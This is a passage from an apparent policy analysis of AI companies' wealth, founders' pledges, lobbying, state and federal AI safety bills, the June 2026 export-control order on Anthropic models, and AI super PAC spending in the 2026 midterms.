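Companies with existing customers and a way to reach them have a further advantage. About 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through large cloud companies' online marketplaces, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee on each sale, sell competing models and can see some of Anthropic's prices. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she ran the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts"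 that regulators had worried about.

However, a leading company's market advantage is less secure than it looks. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, when customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive, but that Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45 per cent in three months. Customers can evidently move between the leading companies, though it is much harder for a new company to become one of them.

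The evidence that safety policy caused the concentration of wealth is thin, mainly because there has been so little safety policy. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. In those 14 months, no federal law required a company to get a licence before training a frontier model, or even to test one. California's law exempted smaller companies from costs that might have kept them out of the market. Anthropic's revenue was growing fast enough to explain the price, though investors may also have expected future rules to protect the company. Investors did not bid up AI shares when a slowdown seemed possible in September.

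American limits on selling advanced chips to China are the most likely exception. The government adopted them for national security, and Amodei has long defended them partly on safety grounds. By depriving Chinese start-ups of chips, the limits also protect American companies from those companies' cheap open-weight models. But they don't protect Anthropic from OpenAI or a new American rival, and Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models despite the limits.

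A company's own safety decisions can also concentrate access to AI. Restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview was a reasonable way to get flaws repaired quickly, but for nine weeks it gave some of the world's richest companies a tool that smaller competitors could not buy. Although this advantage was brief, it is better evidence than any law passed so far for the charge that safety measures concentrate wealth.

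Evidence from privacy law suggests that protective rules can increase market concentration. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites as the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in May 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, by 15 per cent for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in that market rose by 17 per cent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

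The law could help Google and Facebook whether or not they had wanted it, and a strict AI law could have the same effect on large AI developers. To find out, researchers could adapt the study's method and record how many companies train models of a given capability, and who buys from them, before and after a law takes effect. The law is probably responsible if small developers quit in the places it covers but survive elsewhere, while the price of computing power is a more likely cause if they quit everywhere.

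### What the companies promise to give back

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, listed their holdings from the first version of the prospectus. After the sale they had about 1.66 billion shares between them, worth $138 billion at $83 each. Eighty per cent of that is $110 billion, so keeping the pledge in full would leave them with $28 billion, or about $4 billion each.

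The founders would give up an enormous amount if they kept their pledges, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Anthropic's own filing describes the pledges as voluntary and not legally binding. A founder can make part of such a pledge irrevocable by moving shares into a donor-advised fund, an account from which the money can go only to charity. On 30 September, Amodei had 4.6 million shares in such funds, about 2 per cent of the 245 million listed under his name. He no longer owned them but could still vote them. The founders had good reasons to wait, since shares in a private company are hard to sell and these have risen greatly in value. Now that the shares trade publicly, how quickly the founders part with them will be a fair test of the pledge.

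In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*). The board may add 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by a further 50 per cent above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

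However, Anthropic owns the fund outright. It set the fund up as a company rather than a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, but a charity's directors have a legal duty to serve its purpose, and state officials can enforce that duty. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the money.

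Anthropic also says that roughly 20 per cent of its shares will go to the public good. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) explains that this total combines the fund, the founders' pledges and a programme in which the company matches shares that employees promise to give away. The founders own about 10 per cent of the company, counting every possible share, and their pledges make up 8 points of the total. The fund makes up 5, which leaves about 7 for the employees and the matching programme. At least the founders' 8 points depend on promises that no court would enforce.

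In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed something stricter, the Windfall Clause. An AI company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever reached an extraordinary level, measured as a share of world output. It would sign before anyone knew which company would earn such profits. Each company would probably never have to pay, so its directors could justify the promise to shareholders as a cheap way to earn goodwill.

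The proposal left the rates open. Suppose a company owed 1 per cent of any profit between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of any profit above that. With world output at about $120 trillion, payments would begin at a profit of $120 billion a year and the higher rate at $1.2 trillion. A company that made $1.5 trillion would pay $10.8 billion on the first band and $60 billion on the second, a total of less than 5 per cent of its profit.

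Anthropic would have owed nothing in 2026 under a clause that applies only to profits. It made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, and its founders became worth $20 billion each that autumn. Investors pay for profits they expect years later, so people can make fortunes before such a clause requires any payment.

Sam Altman suggested a way around that problem in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. He wanted the United States to tax large companies 2.5 per cent of their market value every year, paid in shares that would go into a fund for every adult citizen. A similar tax would apply to private land. The following table applies the four ideas to Anthropic at the offer price. For Altman's tax, it counts only the shares that existed.

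| Arrangement | Calculation | Yield | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 80% of $138 billion | $110 billion, once | Nothing but reputation |
| Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares at $83 | $70 billion, once | Anthropic's own board |
| Windfall Clause, with the rates above | Profit below $120 billion | Nothing | A contract, if the company signed one |
| Altman's tax | 2.5% of $1.1 trillion | $28 billion a year | The law, if Congress passed one |

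Altman's tax would yield only about $100 a year from Anthropic for each American adult, though it would also apply to every other large company. If Anthropic's share price stayed the same, the total collected from it would exceed the founders' pledge in about four years. The most generous promise in the table is one of the easiest to break, and the two that could bind a company are still only proposals.

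OpenAI's history shows that even binding promises can be undone. Its cap on profits was part of its legal structure, but the company removed the cap when investors wanted ordinary stock. Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the company negotiated for nearly a year with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and made several changes as a result. The attorneys general had power over the deal because state law protects a charity's assets. That protection did not save the cap, but it probably helped the Foundation get a stake worth $130 billion. No official has similar power over the Anthropic founders' pledges.

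The Foundation has so far given away little of its wealth. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and its grants that year came to about $41 million, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). But 2025 is an unfair year to judge by, because the Foundation received its new shares only in late October, and it has promised to spend $25 billion on health and protecting society from AI's dangers. Its grants for 2026 and 2027 will be more informative. Nearly all of its directors, including Altman, also sit on the board of the business, so the people who decide when to sell the Foundation's OpenAI shares for charity also have to think about the share price.

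None of these promises would cover the profits of other companies that use AI. In a survey by the non-profit Just Capital, reported by Quartz, executives said they would direct about 28 per cent of their gains from AI to shareholders, 30 per cent to research and development, and 17 per cent to training workers. Amodei's January essay called for progressive taxes, possibly aimed specifically at AI companies, and told rich people to support a well-designed one before an angry public wrote a bad one. A tax would apply to the executives in that survey and to the AI founders who have pledged nothing. It would also test the leaders' intentions better than another pledge, because a company has to decide whether to lobby for or against a particular bill.

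## What AI companies have asked lawmakers for

The main explanations for why AI companies warn of catastrophe predict different decisions about which legal restrictions the companies will accept on their own business. A company seeking regulatory capture should support costly rules that burden its rivals more than itself. A company that wants to be left alone should oppose every binding rule. A company that fears its own product should support rules that restrict its own models, even if they cost it money.

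A company's position on a bill doesn't always show which of these motives it has. A company could support a rule for any reason if the rule only requires what it already does, and a frightened company might still oppose a badly written bill. The best evidence therefore comes from bills that would have imposed new burdens on the companies, and from the changes they requested. Letters, testimony and leaked drafts are more useful than federal lobbying disclosures, which list the bills a company lobbied on and the money it spent but don't have to include which side it took.

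### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" to reducing the risks of powerful AI. He proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). In a transcript carried by Hygo News, he also asked for audits by independent experts and for tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself.

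Altman said that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, GeekWire (2023) reported. He told the senators he did not want to slow small companies or open-source projects. A leader who sincerely feared AI would make such a request, but so might one seeking regulatory capture, because a licence that exempts small companies can still stop one that grows large enough to compete. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who testified alongside Altman, also favoured an agency, but had no frontier AI company to protect.

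OpenAI had already asked European officials for lighter rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes documents that Time obtained through freedom-of-information requests, including a seven-page paper OpenAI sent to officials in September 2022. The EU's draft AI Act imposed strict duties on "high-risk" systems, and legislators were considering putting all general-purpose AI in that category. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work, and wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions.

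The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 contained much of what OpenAI had asked for. Legislators dropped the amendment, added an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted, and set a shorter list of duties for powerful general-purpose models, including risk assessments. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose AI, so the changes can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

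OpenAI's two requests do not strictly contradict each other. It wrote the European paper eight months before the Senate hearing, and the paper concerned a model far too weak to escape human control, while the licence Altman proposed was for the most powerful systems. But Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures and then refused to let them become a legal minimum. OpenAI also asked for strict rules only in general terms, when Congress had no bill to pass, but asked for lighter rules in detailed comments on a law that Europe was already drafting. This fits a wish for light regulation better than it fits fear of AI or an attempt at regulatory capture.

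The final AI Act of 2024 put duties on developers of all general-purpose models and stricter duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties, while Meta refused to sign.

By May 2025, Altman had stopped asking for licences. That month he told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). The Washington Post reported that he called requiring government approval before a release "disastrous". If he wanted licences in 2023 because powerful models were dangerous, he should have wanted them more in 2025, when the models were much more capable. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or about the government after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. He may also have seen that licences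 would now delay OpenAI while Chinese rivals caught up.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the companies had to respond to an actual bill, SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, more than any model known at the time. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. In the bill's final version, the shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so a company could still have published an open-weight model.

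OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that he was only asking the large laboratories to do what they had already promised. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

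Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener to object. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be held liable for how other people used them. The venture capital firm a16z campaigned against the bill on behalf of start-ups, although the $100 million threshold exempted nearly all of them. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, complained that the thresholds could change.

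Anthropic said in July that it would support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. It asked him to drop a proposed state regulator and to have California punish companies for catastrophes instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. Wiener accepted many of the changes. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

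Anthropic wanted less enforcement in advance, arguing that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so the state might require the wrong ones. That was a fair point in 2024. But a penalty that comes only after a disaster, like product liability, works least well against the largest disasters. Anthropic was warning about those disasters while asking the state to give up some of its power to act before they happened.

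Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

The response to SB 1047 is strong evidence against the idea that the whole industry uses fear to obtain barriers to entry. The bill would have burdened a handful of rich companies and left small ones alone, and most of the rich companies fought it. Their opposition is consistent with simply wanting less regulation, though each could also have had honest objections to the text. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his company xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it. Many of them had a financial stake in companies that the bill would have restricted,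 which makes their support better evidence of sincere concern than anything their employers wrote about it.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In 2025 Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. They also may not punish employees who report a danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic then took in every 75 minutes.

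Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, KQED reported. The law required little change from Anthropic, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published plans like those it requires, as Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* pointed out. Anthropic later wrote that the law formalised practices that responsible laboratories already followed. It argued that this was the law's purpose, since a company under pressure from competitors could otherwise quietly abandon its promises.

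Sincere concern could explain the endorsement, because a company that fears a race should want to stop its rivals from neglecting safety. A company could also support such a law to gain a reputation for caution while giving up almost nothing. The endorsement would have been stronger evidence of concern if SB 53 had kept its requirement for outside audits, which lawmakers removed shortly before passing it.

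OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had a safety agreement with the federal government or followed the European code. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and a16z, lobbied against the bill. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI said it was "pleased" that the law created a path towards harmonised federal rules, according to a letter by the California congresswoman Matsui (2025). Meta called the law a positive step. Praising a law after it is signed helps a company's reputation and can't make the law stricter, so these compliments are poor evidence of what the companies wanted.

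New York's RAISE Act lost more of its force after the legislature passed it. The June 2025 version barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to replace much of the text with duties modelled on SB 53. The agreement removed the ban on risky releases and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Companies must still report serious incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, and a new state office will oversee them.

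Jack Clark of Anthropic had said that the June version might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations and endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, the assembly member who wrote it, replied that it did not apply to small companies. Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, said the bill would only hurt the United States. The AI Alliance, a group that included Meta, campaigned against the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the final version while asking for a federal law.

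So Anthropic hesitated over two bills that restricted what it could do and was much warmer about two that mainly required disclosure. It still accepted more regulation than its competitors did. In 2026 it backed a Massachusetts bill that OpenAI opposed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI's executives asked the state to consider a requirement closer to one in Illinois.

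### The fight over state laws

As states passed their own laws, much of the industry asked Washington for preemption, a federal rule that replaces or forbids state laws on the same subject. In comments to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI proposed relief from state rules for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government, and Google also asked for preemption. In its comments, Anthropic asked the government to test powerful models and tighten limits on chip exports.

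In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed it in a New York Times essay and asked for a federal transparency law, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. By August OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing another attempt to block state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

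Companies can have a respectable reason for wanting preemption, since a patchwork of state laws is hardest on small companies. A company seeking regulatory capture might even have preferred the patchwork. One way to judge whether a proposal is deregulation is to look at what federal rules would replace the state laws, and the ten-year freeze would have replaced them with almost nothing.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | a16z |
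|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (2024) | Opposed | Leaned in favour | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Not applicable |
| SB 53 (2025) | Sought another way to comply; welcomed the law later | Endorsed | Trade group opposed | Welcomed the law after signing | Trade group opposed |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Supported the final text | Criticised the June text, supported the final one | No prominent position | Belonged to a group that opposed | Opposed |
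| Overriding state AI laws (2025) | In favour | Only with a strong federal law | In favour | In favour | In favour |

The positions of a16z and Meta in the table best fit a simple desire for less regulation. OpenAI and Google accepted some binding rules, mostly when the rules were light or already certain to pass. Anthropic's positions are the closest to what you would expect from a company sincerely concerned about safety, but it never fully endorsed the bill that would have restricted it most. None of the five companies campaigned for a costly rule aimed mainly at smaller rivals.

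*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that in recent decades technology companies in general have rarely lobbied for new regulatory barriers against competitors, and have more often used existing regulations to their advantage. Facebook may be an exception. In 2021 Zuckerberg suggested that platforms should keep their legal immunity only if they could show they had systems for removing unlawful material, and critics noted that Facebook could afford such systems more easily than a start-up.

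President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A month later he signed an executive order against state AI laws, but Jung argues that overriding them will take a bipartisan compromise.

Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, offered a 269-page draft bill on 4 June 2026. It would have frozen state laws on AI development and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Both the freeze and the audits would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft would also have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million, Broadband Breakfast's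 *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported. The Tech Oversight Project told Gizmodo that the draft would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

Anthropic responded within a week that Congress should not block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law covering catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a bill called the FRONTIER Act, with provisions for independent audits and duties that depend on a developer's size. The bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

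Senators were meanwhile negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had given the effort new urgency. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. No bill had been introduced, despite the most prominent warnings yet.

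### What experts say about industry influence

The companies' written positions don't show how they influence lawmakers in private. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, tried to find out through 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and one was with a group. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

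The team defined regulatory capture more broadly than most critics of AI companies do. Its definition requires a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so persuading a government to pass a weak law, or none, can count as capture. Most of the experts worried about this outcome. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

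| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, of 17 | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions lawmakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers or supplying their computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or sharing only favourable ones |
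| Status | 7 | Using technical or social prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing the press, which then influences lawmakers |

Agenda-setting is the channel closest to the dispute over warnings, because a company that talks about extinction may influence which dangers lawmakers think about. But the experts' examples of agenda-setting included arguments against regulation, such as the claim that rules would make America lose an AI race with China, and voluntary safety policies like Anthropic's, which several experts thought could set the terms for later laws. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want their existing practices written into law, so that they could avoid new costs while competitors had to catch up. SB 53 followed that pattern a year later, although its revenue threshold spared the smallest competitors.

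The study's sample was small, and the researchers found some participants through people they knew. They counted how many interviews named a channel, which does not measure how much it changed any law, and showing experts a list probably prompted some of the answers. Most of the experts did not think companies had yet captured American AI policy. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047, in which companies mostly pushed for weaker rules, as the experts had expected.

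If AI companies mainly want weak rules, as the experts worry, governments need their own technical staff and independent sources of information, which Wei and colleagues recommend. Exempting small developers would solve much of the problem if the companies mainly wanted to shut out competitors instead. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later study of the industry's influence by the AI Accountability Lab, draws on the experience of tobacco, drug and oil regulation and calls for binding rules on dealings between government and industry.

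### The export-control order of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 Amodei published an essay and a policy proposal asking for mandatory testing of frontier models and government authority to block dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Two days later the government blocked Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

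Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. This was not the kind of power Amodei had proposed. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The firm called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones.

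Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the public never saw the order. Officials cited national security, and *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) connected this to concern that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might misuse advanced models. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

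The government let Anthropic serve some trusted partners in late June, lifted the controls on 30 June, and allowed general access to Fable to resume the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards, but Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

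Ten days before his executive order, Trump called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, DW reported, and OpenAI complied. In October, an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

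These events show that a company can ask for oversight and get a kind it did not want. Amodei had proposed legislation, but Anthropic instead faced a secret order with no published standard and lost access to its best products for 19 days. After the order, Anthropic said the government should block models only through a fair and transparent process. The episode seriously weakens the theory that Anthropic's warnings reliably win it favourable rules.

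Anthropic may still have had influence, despite the order. It negotiated the end of the restrictions in private, and outsiders can't tell whether the government got better safeguards or Anthropic got easy terms. A small company might not have reached the Commerce secretary so quickly. An unpublished system of approvals could still suit large companies in the long run, even though its first target was one of them, because they have the lawyers and contacts to deal with it. The timing doesn't prove that Amodei's essay led to the order.

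### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a leaked, confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill contained the proposals the company had advocated since June.

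Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the independent evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reported that the court would also have to consider how much blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

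The word "imminent" could matter a great deal. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of helping someone kill a million people, the expected number of deaths would be 10,000, far above the threshold of 50, but a judge might not call a 1 per cent chance imminent.

Under Anthropic's draft, third-party evaluators would check companies for catastrophic risks. The evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft set no standards for evaluators. Both proposals would override the main parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.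 Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, failures to contain a model and the dangers of automating AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and that Congress should guard it against abuse, without setting the bar so high that nobody could use it. He said the thresholds came directly from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for, while Anthropic's draft used them to limit when a government could act, so the same thresholds can produce laws of different breadth.

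Mowshowitz thought the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. The June order gave Anthropic good reason for that fear. However, Cimino said the bill would leave export controls in place, so it would not have prevented another order like the one in June.

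The draft is poor evidence for a plan to shut out competitors, because cheap audits and a high bar for blocking would make the market easier to enter. It is much closer to the kind of capture that worried Wei's experts, in which an industry gets a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June that only a rigorous federal law could justify preempting state laws. Anthropic may have judged that a divided Congress would pass nothing stronger, but the FRONTIER Act was stricter in important respects and already had sponsors from both parties.

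Anger from safety advocates led Anthropic to promise to revise the draft within days, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino said the new version would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. Most of the people who forced these concessions shared Anthropic's fear of AI, and they learned of its proposals only because somebody leaked the draft.

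## Money in elections, safety research and outside evaluation

Besides proposing bills, a company can try to influence AI policy by hiring lobbyists, supporting candidates and paying for research that lawmakers rely on. People who think the industry uses safety to win favourable rules point to this spending, as do people who think the industry is spending to avoid safety rules. Much of the money is on the public record, but its effects are hard to measure, partly because some of the richest people in AI funded opposing sides in 2026.

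### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. According to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, that was 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any large technology company.

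The AI start-ups still spend less on lobbying than Google. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, lists first-half spending of about $6.5 million for Google, $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI. Google's spending had barely changed from earlier years, while OpenAI's had almost doubled and Anthropic's had almost tripled.

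These sums are tiny for such companies. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic took in $3.53 million in less than half an hour. Spending more also doesn't guarantee results. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, even though the company's lobbying budget was growing faster than OpenAI's or Google's.

The totals are also weak evidence of what the companies wanted. Anthropic has argued for some rules and against others, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Companies also lobby about data centres, chip exports and government contracts, and they don't have to disclose how much they spend on each. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, so a company would have had more to lobby about whatever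 its aims.

### Two networks in the midterms

Much larger sums went into the November 2026 elections for Congress. Most of the AI money came through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give to candidates. These super PACs belonged to two rival networks, each with separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its central non-profit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according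 to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026).

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026) puts all outside spending on House and Senate races at $4.0 billion by mid-November, so the AI groups accounted for about 2 per cent of it. The table shows some of the races where they spent the most or opposed each other.

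| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | None listed | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida's 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
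| Montana's 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | None listed | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which made him an obvious target for Leading the Future. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on his primary, the most expensive House primary of the year. Public First, which backed Bores, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future an opponent of regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

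After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and linked this to public anger about data centres and jobs. In South Carolina, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, attacked her opponent for having the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline". In the general election, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

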